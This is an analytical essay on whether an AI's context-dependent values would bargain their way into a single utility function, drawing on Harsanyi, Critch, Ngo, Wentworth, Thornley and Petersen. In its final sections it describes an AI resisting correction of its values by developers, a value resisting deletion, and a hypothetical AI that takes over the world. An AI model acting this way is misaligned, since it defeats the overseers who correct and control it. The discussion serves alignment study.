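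### What Harsanyi proved

The economist John Harsanyi gave the most influential argument that a group's utility function should be a weighted sum of its members' functions. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was writing about societies, but nothing in the mathematics requires the members to be people. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out his theorem with three assumptions. Every member's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which means that the member chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The group's own preferences obey the same axioms. And the group respects unanimity: it is indifferent when all its members are, and it prefers one lottery to another when at least one member does and none has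 the opposite preference. It follows that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

where W is the group's utility function, U₁ to Uₙ are the members' functions, and the weights a₁ to aₙ are all positive.

The theorem rules out the curved function from the wet and dry weeks. A system that maximized the function's expected value would obey the axioms, but it would reject the plan with 3.75 more diamonds. That plan leaves the dog-value with no gain in wet weeks, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The system would break unanimity by rejecting a plan that is better by one value and equally good by the other. With Nash bargaining, the system as a whole violates a different assumption, independence.

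Harsanyi's theorem can't show that a set of contextual values will turn into a maximizer, because it assumes that the group already behaves like one. It shows what form the group's utility function must take if the group has one and it respects unanimity. The economists Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen disputed that groups should obey the theorem's independence axiom. They objected that it makes only final results count, so a fair procedure for reaching them has no value in itself.

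A stronger argument for merging assumes nothing about the group's preferences. The mathematician Andrew Critch proves a version of it in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), as a step towards a larger result. He considers two parties who choose a complete policy for a machine, covering everything it might later observe, and who can also choose between policies at random. If no other policy would be better for both of them, the policy they choose maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities. So parties who settle everything in advance and miss no chance to make both better off end up with a merged utility function, whether or not they want one.

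Contextual values may not satisfy even these conditions. A reflex to grab juice doesn't rank lotteries, and a more developed value might still leave some pairs of options unranked. The bids in the doughnut table also change from room to room, so an appetite may not have a single utility function to put into the formula. A fixed ranking could still explain the bids if only the strength of the appetite changes, but if the ranking changes too, one value would have to enter the formula as several parties.

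Unanimity is an equally demanding assumption, because the group must consider every member's preferences in every choice. An inactive value, like the one for company in the juice shop, doesn't influence what the system does, so nothing ensures that the system respects agreement among all its values. A system that ensured this would already have come much closer to judging every situation by one standard.

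The weights also don't show how much influence each member has. Doubling the numbers in one member's utility function and halving that member's weight leaves every choice unchanged. Sen pointed out that a function can correctly predict someone's choices between lotteries without measuring how much that person gains. Mongin and Pivato reply that further assumptions can give the numbers this meaning, and that each set of assumptions should be judged on its merits. For an AI, equal weights in a merged function would be no evidence of a fair compromise between the values that went into it.

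### When the values expect different things

Everything so far assumes that the parties agree about probabilities. If they don't, the case for a single utility function is much harder to make. Mongin and Pivato describe a result for two parties who each maximize expected utility but differ in both what they want and what they believe. If the two rank at least one pair of prospects the same way, no group preferences can both satisfy the expected utility axioms and respect unanimity.

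For each possible state of the world, the group's expected utility contains one probability multiplied by one utility, while a weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities contains two such products. If the parties share beliefs, their common probability factors out and leaves a merged utility. If they share utilities, the common utility factors out and leaves a merged probability. If they differ in both, the two products remain separate because there is no common probability or utility to factor out.

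Critch's main result describes efficient policies in this situation. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always divides the cake equally, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 · 30, or 27. A robot that applies fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's expected utilities after looking at the cake can't match this, because it will either halve the cake or give all of it to the same person whatever the colour, depending on the weights.

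The efficient robot changes its weights as it learns. After observing o, it chooses whatever maximizes

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂]

The robot calculates each party's expected utility using that party's own beliefs, and multiplies the party's original weight by the probability the party gave to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. In effect, they have made a bet with control of the robot as the stake. When their beliefs are the same, the probabilities cancel out, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

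Small differences in accuracy add up. Suppose one party gives each new observation a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.5. If their weights start equal, the ratio after twenty observations is about 38 to 1. A deal that both parties welcomed at the start can end with one of them controlling almost everything. The loser then has a strong reason to reopen it, just as Bob would like to renegotiate once the cake looks red.

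Critch shows that the policy is also the best one for a single maximizer that believes a hidden coin toss decided both how the world works and which utility function it should pursue. For this agent, evidence that the world works as Alice expects is also evidence that the agent should serve Alice. The system can therefore be described as one maximizer, but only by assuming a link between facts and values that neither party believes in.

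How much this matters for contextual values depends on whether they share a model of the world. In Turner's sketch of a planner they do, because they all bid using the same forecasts. Critch's weights would then never shift. One writer on the forum suggests that early in training each heuristic would have its own fragment of knowledge, and that the system would later pool these fragments because doing so improves its predictions. If so, differences in belief would delay merging in crude systems but do little to prevent it in capable ones.

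Critch's theorem also leaves out the disagreement point. A policy that completely ignores Bob counts as efficient, since any change in Bob's favour would leave Alice worse off. Critch lists this as an unsolved problem, along with how to get the parties to be honest about what they want.

### The reward for lying

In 2025, Ngo sketched what he calls coalitional agency, in which an agent of any size consists of smaller agents that compete and cooperate. According to the standard theory, if those smaller agents are expected-utility maximizers, they will form a larger agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo's main objection is that building this sum requires knowing each member's utilities. In general, the only way to learn these is to ask the members, who may gain by lying.

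In the dry week, for example, the system reaches (30, 30) with equal weights and honest reports. If the dog-value reports every unit of care as worth four times its true value, a morning hour scores 4 for dogs and 3 for diamonds, so dogs get all twenty hours. This exaggeration doesn't affect Nash's rule, because multiplying one party's utilities by a constant doesn't change the result. But other false reports can. In a wet week, if the dog-value claimed its no-deal result was 12 units instead of 10 and was believed, the bargain would move from (13.75, 25) to (14.75, 21). Critch similarly warns about parties who exaggerate how well they would do without a deal.

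Ngo would have the members bargain over a procedure instead, and choose one in which each does best by following the rules honestly. His favourite example is sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. Members could also vote, draw lots, or each take sole charge of one type of decision. This last arrangement is close to how contextual values begin, and it gives members no reason to lie, but in the earlier example it leads to (10, 10) when both could have had 30.

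A reader made much the same point against Ngo. Two merging AIs would want a merger that couldn't be made better for both, since otherwise they would arrange a better one, and such mergers produce expected-utility maximizers. Ngo answered with the example of a married couple who each make some decisions alone. Their choices will sometimes clash. Putting one spouse in charge of everything, with instructions to consider the other's interests, could prevent the clashes, but neither would agree to it because they couldn't trust the spouse in charge to keep considering those interests. Ngo thinks rational parties may accept some waste to keep some power.

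His argument fits separate agents better than values inside one system. A contextual value influences decisions with whatever strength training has given it, not a strength it reports, and the rest of the system might be able to measure that strength. Another reader suggested that AIs could solve the problem by letting each other verify their internal workings. Ngo replied that this would work if the code contained an explicit utility function, but not if it was a neural network that nobody could interpret. He added that a party could make its lie true. For example, an AI that threatens to become very angry if it gets no cake could modify itself so that it really would.

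An internal coup among contextual values would have the same effect. If the dog-value quadrupled its own strength, a later inspection would find nothing false. So even a system that reads its own weights accurately would need to know how strong its values were before the bargaining began. Ngo calls his whole account vague and tentative, and he has not shown that contextual values would arrive at the kind of procedure he favours.

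### Utility as a yardstick

Turner is calm about merging because he thinks a utility function exists to serve the agent: "Utility was made by the agent, for the agent". In his view, an agent that wants more diamonds and more dogs cared for adopts a utility function to make trade-offs without wasting opportunities, and it doesn't have to follow that function wherever it leads.

Turner uses this to answer a familiar fear about maximizers, that a function with a reasonable-looking definition may reach its highest value in some grotesque state of the world. An example is a universe tiled half with dog-squiggles and half with diamond-squiggles, tiny patterns that technically count as dogs and diamonds. Turner replies that the AI's original values would weigh against that result, so the AI would reject any function it could foresee leading there. Whatever it did adopt should, as he puts it, "add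 up to normalcy", or at least not differ from it in ways the AI could foresee to be weird and bad. He also expects the AI to concentrate on the situations it is likely to meet, since working out a policy for every strange possibility would waste a great deal of computation.

If an AI's values can still lead it to check the utility function and replace it when it proves misleading, those values keep their separate influence, and the utility function is a tool for carrying out their compromise. After a one-time agreement like the values handshake in the diamond story, the AI's values could no longer lead it to replace the function, so the AI would have to notice any bad consequences before making the agreement.

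The person Turner was replying to then challenged him on both points. They asked why the values would settle for anything less than an explicit utility function covering everything, since that would be the surest way to stop them from ever interfering with each other again, even in unforeseen situations. They also suggested that the individual values might not be very intelligent and could choose a bad function by mistake. The dogs and diamonds example shows how easily that could happen. After several wet weeks, a dog-weight of 0.8 would seem to match the bargain the values had been keeping, but in the first dry week it would leave the diamond-value with nothing.

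## Would the values keep trading until one utility function is left?

The values in Turner's example could make a series of small trades instead of agreeing on a dog-weight in one step, with each trade settling how the system chooses between some pair of outcomes. If the trades continued until every pair was settled, the system would have a utility function, even if no trade was meant to create one. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued at different times that a sensible system could stop before that point and that it couldn't.

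### A veto for every member

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) imagines a two-member committee that orders pizza. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, the other only about getting mushrooms, and each can veto any change to the order. The committee will exchange a plain pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for one with both. But it won't exchange a pizza with only mushrooms for one with only pepperoni, or the reverse.

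The committee's preferences are incomplete, meaning they leave some pairs of options unranked. This differs from finding two options equally good. Someone who likes two pizzas equally will switch from one to the other for a cent, but the committee will refuse because one member would lose a topping they value at more than a cent.

A common argument for utility functions is that an agent without one can be led into a sure loss. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will pay a little for each exchange and end up where it started, with less money. This can't happen to the committee because it accepts only exchanges that leave no member worse off, so after any number of exchanges every member is at least as well off as before. Wentworth argues that committees of this kind can represent any preferences that don't run in a circle, as long as the number of options is finite, though some preferences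 need many members.

Such a committee tends to keep what it has, so its history matters. Two committees with identical members can end up with different pizzas because they started with different ones. Wentworth thinks financial markets behave like this. Traders refuse deals that would leave them worse off, but which deals they accept depends on who has grown rich, so traders in two markets with the same prices can later make different choices. He also thinks the human mind resembles a committee, and would bet that a full scan of a brain would reveal several negotiating optimizers rather than one.

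A veto committee looks like a good model for a lasting compromise because its members keep separate influence without ever agreeing on an exchange rate, but contextual values don't begin with vetoes. In the juice shop, the value for company is inactive, so it can't block anything. It would need a veto that worked while it was inactive, such as one of the automatic safeguards that Turner's AI considers. A reader also asked Wentworth what the committee does when it has neither topping and must pick one. He answered that its preferences don't determine the choice, which depends on the system's internal structure. In a system of contextual values, the choice would probably go to whichever value was more active at the time.

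### Three offers of pizza

Wentworth later changed his mind. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, persuaded him that he had considered only direct exchanges and had forgotten that the members could also sign contracts. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, explain the argument with themselves as the committee. Each assigns the available pizzas a utility:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
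|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Lorell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John Wentworth | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David ranks anchovy above both toppings and John ranks it below both. They start with a cheese pizza and get three offers to trade their pizza for a randomly chosen one. Either of them can veto a trade. For example, John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni.

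Before the offers start, John and David could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on going from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his on going from anchovy to pepperoni. Each concession hurts the man who makes it, but together they let the pair go from mushroom to pepperoni, which both want. They also fill the gap in the pair's joint preferences, which now run from cheese through mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni to sausage.

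Wentworth and Lorell don't calculate how the offers would turn out. If each offer is equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage, there are 64 equally likely series of three offers. The table shows how many of them end with each pizza, and the average utility for each man.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 4 | 14 | 9 | 37 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
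| Both give up their vetoes | 1 | 19 | 7 | 37 | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| Randomized contract | 1 | 17 | 9 | 37 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

If both give up their vetoes, they end up with anchovy less often, so most of the benefit goes to John. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the contract could even leave David worse off if there were many more chances to go from anchovy to pepperoni than from mushroom to anchovy. They propose drawing lots at signing to decide which vetoes are given up. With these offers, John should always give up his veto, and David should give up his with probability two thirds. Anchovy is then as common as without a contract, and the only change is that 3 of the 64 cases move from mushroom to pepperoni.

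Other patterns of offers also have probabilities that work. Anchovy becomes more common as John becomes more likely to give up his veto, and less common as David becomes more likely to give up his. Both effects are continuous, so some combination of the two probabilities leaves the frequency of anchovy unchanged, and the contract only replaces some mushroom with pepperoni.

When they draw lots, David keeps his veto one time in three, and the pair still can't rank anchovy against pepperoni. A utility function can give these two toppings the same number, because both now rank above mushroom and below sausage. That wouldn't have worked for the original gap. If mushroom tied with anchovy, and anchovy with pepperoni, then mushroom would have to tie with pepperoni, but both men prefer pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete when one option is unranked against two others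 and one of those two is better than the other.

The general argument is that when preferences are strongly incomplete, the parties can always sign a randomized contract that shifts probability from some bad outcomes to better ones. Preferences without strong incompleteness can always be written as a utility function. The parties therefore have a reason to keep signing contracts until they behave like a single maximizer. Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, which assumed a group that already obeyed the axioms of expected utility, this argument explains why a group that doesn't obey them would have reason to change.

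### What the contract takes for granted

For the argument to work, David and John must expect the same offers. If David thought pepperoni offers were far more likely than John did, they might find no probabilities that suited them both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that parties with different beliefs could also bet against each other or buy insurance from each other, which might make the argument work anyway, but they don't work this out.

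Both exchanges must also be possible. If nobody ever offered pepperoni for anchovy, John would get nothing for his concession. One reader of the post gave the example of two people who each want to survive. If one dies so that the other can live, no later exchange can compensate the one who died. Permanently deleting a contextual value would be similar, so a value has good reason to refuse any contract that might lead to its deletion.

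The parties' utilities also need to stay fixed. If many vegetarians want to trade their sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, David and John will want a mushroom pizza to trade away. They will want it less as their remaining offers run out. A contract for such cases has to be a policy that accounts for time and new information, because a fixed ranking of pizzas would soon be out of date.

Signing a contract might also cost the traders more than they gain from it. Another reader mentioned a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that a buyer and a seller with private valuations can't always complete every trade that would benefit both. Most economists deny that real markets behave like one big maximizer. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that if those economists are right, traders are missing out on contracts that would benefit them all, and somebody could charge a fee for arranging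 these. But the contracts may also be unsigned because arranging them is expensive.

The oddest assumption is that David and John look only at the pizza in front of them when an offer comes, but think about the whole series of offers when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is inconsistent. They say it would make sense if something far-sighted set the preferences in advance and the system then acted on them short-sightedly, with evolution and the training of neural networks as possible examples.

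### Planning over the whole tree

Wentworth and Lorell's post was prompted by the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to give AIs incomplete preferences so that they would neither resist shutdown nor seek it. Thornley replied that they had considered only one way of acting on such preferences, a veto rule that takes only the next exchange into account. Under his alternative, the agent rejects a series of trades if another available series is at least as good by every member's utility function and better by at least one. It then chooses freely among the rest. He calls this rule Caprice, after a similar one by the philosopher Brian Weatherson.

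Thornley argues that an agent that looks ahead can avoid ending up with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, without filling any gap in its preferences. If the agent doesn't look ahead, it may miss the pepperoni, but it won't know it did, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

Sami Petersen turns this reply into a set of proofs in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen starts from a rule for single choices that Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The rule removes every option that is worse than another, and then every option that is exactly as good as a removed one. Petersen applies the rule to whole plans and adds a memory, so the agent also avoids any plan that was worse than another plan it could have followed earlier.

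Suppose an agent has a mushroom pizza, and its preferences contain the same gaps as David and John's. A shop will exchange mushroom for anchovy, and will give pepperoni only for anchovy. The agent faces this decision tree:

- Keep the mushroom pizza, which ends the matter.
- Exchange it for anchovy, and then either keep the anchovy or exchange it for pepperoni.

One possible plan ends with mushroom pizza, one with anchovy and one with pepperoni. The agent rejects the mushroom plan because it is worse than the pepperoni plan. The agent can't rank the anchovy and pepperoni plans against each other, so it may follow either. A short-sighted veto committee would keep the mushroom pizza, because John would block the exchange for anchovy.

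The memory matters when the trades run the other way. An agent that starts with pepperoni can trade it for anchovy and then trade the anchovy for mushroom. It can't rank anchovy against mushroom, so without a memory it might take the mushroom and end up with a pizza it likes less than the pepperoni. Petersen's rule forbids the second trade because the agent could have kept the pepperoni. The memory only breaks ties, and never makes the agent choose an option it likes less than another available one.

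Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never carries out a plan that is worse than another it could have followed, and extends the result to trees in which chance decides some of the branches. The agent still has gaps in its preferences. It may pick either pizza when offered only mushroom and anchovy, or only anchovy and pepperoni, but it always picks pepperoni over mushroom, and no utility function over pizzas is consistent with all three patterns of choice.

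This refutes the claim that an agent must fill the gaps in its preferences to avoid dominated plans, which are plans that some other available plan beats. It is less useful as a model of a bargain, because in the first tree the agent may stop at anchovy, which John likes less than the mushroom pizza they already had. John would have vetoed that result, but Petersen's rule does not prevent it. In the discussion of the post, Petersen stressed that the proofs concern one agent whose preferences have gaps. Petersen added that building such an agent out of several smaller ones is a different project, and that collusion among them looks like the first big obstacle. Contextual values would need a rule that protected each of them as well as the system.

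### When the offers are uncertain

Wentworth replied to Thornley that an agent can look ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. In the first tree, for example, the shop might have run out of pepperoni. He thought that small decision trees hide this problem because they implicitly assign zero probability to most trades.

Thornley replied that the agent could use probabilities. Let q be the chance that the shop has pepperoni. If the agent exchanges its mushroom pizza for anchovy and takes pepperoni when it can, John's expected utility is

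3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

This is higher than the 2 he gets from mushroom only if q is above one half. David's is 3 − q, which is always higher than the 1 he gets from mushroom. If q is above one half, the agent should make the exchange. If q is lower, the agent can't rank the two plans and may keep the mushroom. It will then sometimes miss a pepperoni pizza that was available, but it hasn't knowingly chosen something worse.

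Another participant thought the agent should make the exchange anyway, because it would end with either pepperoni, which is better than mushroom, or anchovy, which isn't ranked below mushroom. Thornley objected that this principle leads in a circle. Anchovy and pepperoni stay unranked even if one of them improves slightly. Under the principle, plain anchovy would be better than a gamble between a slightly worse anchovy pizza and a slightly better pepperoni one, because it is better than the first and unranked against the second. For the same reason, the gamble would be better than plain pepperoni. So anchovy would be better than pepperoni, and swapping the names shows that pepperoni would also be better than anchovy.

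Philosophers disagree about related cases. Suppose an agent can't rank anchovy pizza against pepperoni, and a coin toss has decided which of two closed boxes holds which pizza. The left box also holds a dollar. However the coin landed, the agent has to compare one pizza plus a dollar with the other pizza, and a dollar may be too little to settle the choice. One principle therefore permits the agent to take the right box. Another requires it to take the left, which offers the same chance of each pizza plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson defend the requirement in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. A committee of expected-utility maximizers would also take the left box, since every member expects to do better with it. Agents with gaps in their preferences can therefore still have firm preferences about gambles, and a group of values might agree on which gamble to take even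 if it couldn't rank the possible outcomes.

### Do the gaps close anyway?

Wentworth also worried that an agent following Petersen's rule would still fill the gaps in its preferences, only at the start. As he understood the rule, the agent picks one of the acceptable plans at the beginning and then behaves as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan.

Petersen had tried to answer this worry with the example of a mule that is both hungry and thirsty and can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, anyone can predict that it will get there. This doesn't mean it now prefers hay to water, because it could have gone the other way, and might do so if someone put it back in the middle. Wentworth replied that for a problem like shutdown, he cared about what the agent actually does, not which other plans it would have found acceptable.

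Whether a compromise among values lasts depends largely on how long the system's plans are. A system that chose a new plan every week could follow its value for dogs one week and its value for diamonds the next. If it instead chose a single plan for its whole existence, it could arbitrarily pick one that favoured diamonds throughout, and its value for dogs would never affect a decision again.

Unexpected offers can also close gaps. Suppose an agent chooses anchovy over pepperoni, believing that this is its last decision, and is then offered mushroom. Its preferences don't rank mushroom against anchovy, but it turns mushroom down because it remembers that it could have had pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom. Petersen uses the term "trammelling" for this effect, in which an agent's past options settle a choice that its preferences leave open. As the agent passes up more options, they could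 settle more of its choices, until its behaviour looked like a maximizer's.

Petersen proves some limits on this. If surprises change only the order of the choices and never add new outcomes, no trammelling happens. If they add new outcomes, trammelling can happen, but some options always remain acceptable. Petersen sorts the options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. At least one option in each class remains acceptable, however many surprises the agent meets. For example, if the agent could compare plans for dogs with each other and plans for diamonds with each other, but never a dog plan with a diamond plan, its best plan of each kind would always remain acceptable.

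Sorting the options like this works only if an agent that can compare X with Y and Y with Z can also compare X with Z. David and John's preferences don't meet this condition, because they can compare mushroom with sausage, and sausage with anchovy, but not mushroom with anchovy. A veto committee will fail the condition whenever all its members prefer some outcome to two others that they disagree about, which must be very common. The guarantee about new outcomes therefore applies to systems whose values concern entirely separate matters, but not to most systems in which trades between values could be beneficial.

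Wentworth noticed that in Thornley's examples the agent doesn't care whether it keeps its gaps. Thornley agreed, and had already called this a serious limitation of his proposal. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to protect that preference, because losing it might lead to choices the agent now considers bad. But if it can't rank X and Y, acquiring a preference for X only leads it to a choice it already found acceptable. Gaps can therefore survive in such an agent, but it has no particular reason to keep them.

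Contextual values may be more exposed to this pressure than the far-sighted agents in Petersen's proofs. Thornley granted that a far-sighted designer could have reason to complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, and that training might do the same. Many contextual values come from training and respond mainly to the system's immediate situation. People who hide their Oreos show the same mixture of foresight and short-sightedness, so the assumption that looked odd for David and John fits them rather well.

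### What every trade would cost

Quintin Pope objects to the idea that values would merge completely because the work of checking what each value favors in every future context could grow exponentially. This objection doesn't depend on the logic of preferences. The trades he had in mind include insurance contracts, in which a value might lose a little in ordinary weeks in return for more influence during a rare crisis.

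Pope gave no figures, but a simple count shows the problem. Suppose a context consists of the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether juice is in view, whether the friend is present and whether it is hot. Each additional question doubles the number of contexts. The table assumes fifty values and also counts pairs of contexts, since a typical trade gives up something in one context to gain something in another.

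| Questions | Contexts | Polls of a value | Pairs of contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 51,200 | about 524,000 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 52 million | about 550 billion |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 54 billion | about 580 quadrillion |

Thirty questions is a small number for a system that deals with the real world, and the table leaves out the order in which contexts occur. A contract covering ten situations in a row, each of which could be any of the 1,024 contexts in the top row, would have to allow for about 10³⁰ possible sequences.

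The number of contracts required is a stronger objection to some ways of merging than to others. A system that negotiated a separate contract for each pair of contexts would never finish. But it could instead adopt one exchange rate for every context, as the system with dry and wet weeks could do with a fixed dog-weight. Once every context uses the same rate, trading between contexts brings no further gain, so the system doesn't need the 580 quadrillion contracts. The shared rate works roughly like prices, which let people trade without bartering.

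Choosing the rate is then difficult, because whether a given weight is a good deal for the dog-value depends on how often wet weeks will come and what the mornings will be worth. The system could estimate both from a sample of imagined contexts. Ten thousand samples would give a fair idea of what usually happens, but they would have only about a 1% chance of including a particular context that occurs one time in a million. Each value would therefore be accepting a rate whose effects in rare situations were unknown.

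Turner's view that a system should make itself coherent only in the situations it expects to meet fits well with this. A simple rule would be to settle a context in advance if

N · p · g > c

where N is the number of future occasions, p is the chance that the context arises on each of them, g is what the values gain if they have already settled it, and c is the cost of settling it. Suppose the system expects 500 more weeks, and settling a certain kind of week would gain it 4 diamonds each time, at a cost of 4 diamonds' worth of planning. If that kind of week comes every other week, the expected gain is 1,000 diamonds. If it comes once in a thousand weeks, the expected gain is 2 diamonds, and the values do better to leave the matter open.

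None of these writers makes the comparison, but economists have studied firms that deliberately do something similar. A firm and its supplier rarely write a contract for every possible event, because it can be cheaper to deal with an unlikely one if it happens. They still need to know who decides when the contract doesn't cover an event, and economists pay close attention to who holds that power. Among contextual values, the active value would hold it by default. A gap in the agreement would therefore be of more benefit to a value that expected to be active in unfamiliar situations, and that value might resist closing it.

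### The case for one explicit function

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on decision theory, asked Turner why the values would stop short of an explicit utility function covering every situation. An agreement limited to expected situations leaves the values in conflict over the rest. With an explicit function, the system already has a standard for new situations, even if it still has to work out what that standard implies.

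Wei Dai also thought that an explicit function would make it easier for the system to merge with other agents. Two AIs with explicit functions could combine them in a weighted sum and build a successor to maximize it. An AI governed by a coalition of values would be harder to merge with, because the value in control when the AI agreed to the merger might be inactive when the AI had to honour the agreement. The other AI might need terms that satisfied every value that could later take control. Ngo accepted that an explicit function would also be easier for the other AI to verify. So an AI whose rivals were merging might have reason to make its own values explicit, even if they caused few problems internally.

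Writing down a utility function that covers everything is hard. The dog-value learned to respond to dogs, and may be undefined for simulated dogs or for animals halfway between dogs and wolves. Somebody, or some part of the system, must extend each value to such cases before the function can apply to them. The values could postpone this work by agreeing that the function will include whatever each of them would conclude after enough thought. But then the function wouldn't really be explicit, and the values could still conflict over how to interpret it.

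Mistakes are also more harmful in an explicit utility function than in a limited agreement. A limited agreement goes wrong only in the contexts it covers, and the values can still correct it. An error in a function that covers everything can affect every decision, including whether to replace the function. The risk of choosing a bad function, which Wei Dai also raised, gives the values a reason to start with limited agreements and extend them as they learn. This would delay a complete merger but not rule it out.

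### More computing power and more contexts

Greater capability should make all these calculations easier, but in the table of contexts, doubling a system's computing power lets it consider only one more yes-or-no question, and a millionfold increase adds about twenty. A more capable system would probably also notice more distinctions, have more options and deal with others in more ways. If each doubling of its computing power added more than one relevant question, it would settle a shrinking share of its possible contexts as it improved.

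But the table assumes that every context needs separate treatment, and learning systems rarely work like that. A neural network can make good predictions about situations it has never seen, because it learns regularities that many situations share. Suppose the strength of each value depends only on the answers to single questions and on how pairs of answers combine. With thirty questions, the system would then have to learn 30 single effects and 435 pair effects for each value, instead of treating about 1.1 billion contexts separately. The exponential growth Pope describes is the worst case, and nobody has measured how close the contextual values of a real system come to it.

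If capability does make bargaining easier faster than it multiplies the contexts, the gaps won't all close at the same time. Values will first settle the conflicts that come up often and do them a lot of harm. The conflicts left open will mostly be rare or unimportant, so a compromise that depended only on the difficulty of bargaining would survive mainly where it made little difference. Some rare conflicts have very high stakes, but values would have reason to settle those early too. For example, a system may get only one first chance to rewrite its own values, and a value that risked deletion then would have a strong reason to reach a settlement in advance.

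## What would further training do to the compromise?

The bargains described so far assume that each value has a fixed strength, but those strengths come from training. Each update strengthens whatever computation led to reward, even if that upsets an agreement among the values. Researchers call the resulting changes value drift. If an AI keeps learning, the strengths of its values can change soon after they reach a compromise.

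The wet weeks show what this does to a bargain. Under Nash's rule, they ended with 13.75 units of care and 25 diamonds. Suppose that rewards for mining make the diamond-value active in the mornings too, so that it now wins m of the dog-value's ten hours. Without a deal, the week ends with 10 − m units of care and 10 + 4m diamonds. As long as m is no more than 3.75, Nash's rule now selects

(13.75 − m, 25 + 4m)

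Each morning hour that the diamond-value gains through training moves the bargain one hour in its favour. If the values kept to the old terms, the diamond-value would still get 25 diamonds. Once m passes 3.75, it would get more than that without a deal, and so would have no reason to cooperate.

A merged utility function could also drift, because an update could change its exchange rate between dogs and diamonds. In Turner's diamond story, the values handshake comes only after the AI has taken over the world and controls its own learning. The values then stay fixed at least partly because no outside training can change them. Drift also stops when training stops. Developers usually fix a chatbot's weights before releasing it, so a compromise inside it would face new updates only if they used that chatbot to train a later version.

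### A value that helps with every task

The AI in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* learns from a series of increasingly hard tasks, such as walking to a diamond, winning at chess and finding its way through mazes. Each time it succeeds, it ends up near a diamond and gets a reward. Training therefore strengthens the diamond-value in every task, but strengthens a value for solving mazes only in the maze tasks.

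Seeking power also helps with many tasks, and Turner expects training to turn it into a value of its own. At first the AI might reason each time that more power would bring more diamonds. After enough rewards, it would seek power without that reasoning. The value for human approval stays weak because approval rarely causes a reward. The AI rarely thinks about earning approval, so training rarely strengthens such thoughts.

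How far the values drift apart depends on how much each reward strengthens a value. Suppose the values for power and approval both start with a strength of 1, and that power helps in 80% of rewarded tasks and approval in 10%. The table compares two simple rules for how a value changes each time it helps.

| Rewarded tasks | Power to approval, if strength rises by 0.01 | Power to approval, if strength rises by 1% |
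|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 500 | 3.3 to 1 | 33 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 to 1 | about 1,060 to 1 |

With fixed steps, the ratio never exceeds 8 to 1, so approval keeps at least a ninth of the total strength. Its share shrinks towards zero if the steps are proportional.

In the discussion of the story, Turner and a critic argued about a similar difference. The critic suggested that the values that best match what the trainers reward would end up exponentially stronger than values that match it slightly less well. He thought other mechanisms could have the same effect, such as long training on varied data or a winner-takes-all contest between values. Turner had expected occasional reward mistakes to matter only roughly in proportion to their number. He tentatively granted that if the difference in strength was exponential, a few values, or even one, would control many more situations,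 and fewer values might take part in the handshake.

Turner expects a sufficiently advanced AI to learn to predict how training updates will change its values. It predicts that if it comes to care less about diamonds, there will be fewer diamonds, so its diamond-value counts against any plan that leads to such a change. Its other values likewise give it reason to keep its value for power from growing at their expense. The AI faces an alignment problem of its own, because it wants to keep getting smarter, but the updates that make it smarter can also change what it wants. An AI that solved this problem might also resist developers who tried to correct its values.

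Foresight may not be enough to preserve the compromise. One commenter on the story describes a person who decides not to open a web page because it would reinforce a habit they don't want, but sometimes opens it anyway. The commenter adds that an AI could miss a change in itself. After an update, it might value diamonds as before except when it sees a red object. The commenter calls this example unrealistic, but it shows why contextual values are hard to monitor, since an AI that tested itself only in rooms without red objects would find nothing wrong.

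Values can also drift without any conflict. Another writer on the forum contrasts heroin, which creates a new desire, with how people slowly change a political opinion as the culture around them changes. Each step is small, and the person may never feel torn. An internal coup is at least a particular change that the AI's threatened values could lead it to oppose, whereas gradual drift may never seem worth resisting.

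### How much does early training matter?

Turner's story also requires an early value to survive much later training. The AI's early rule of approaching nearby diamonds already earns rewards, so later updates build on it and leave little for a rival value to add, an effect Turner compares to job security.

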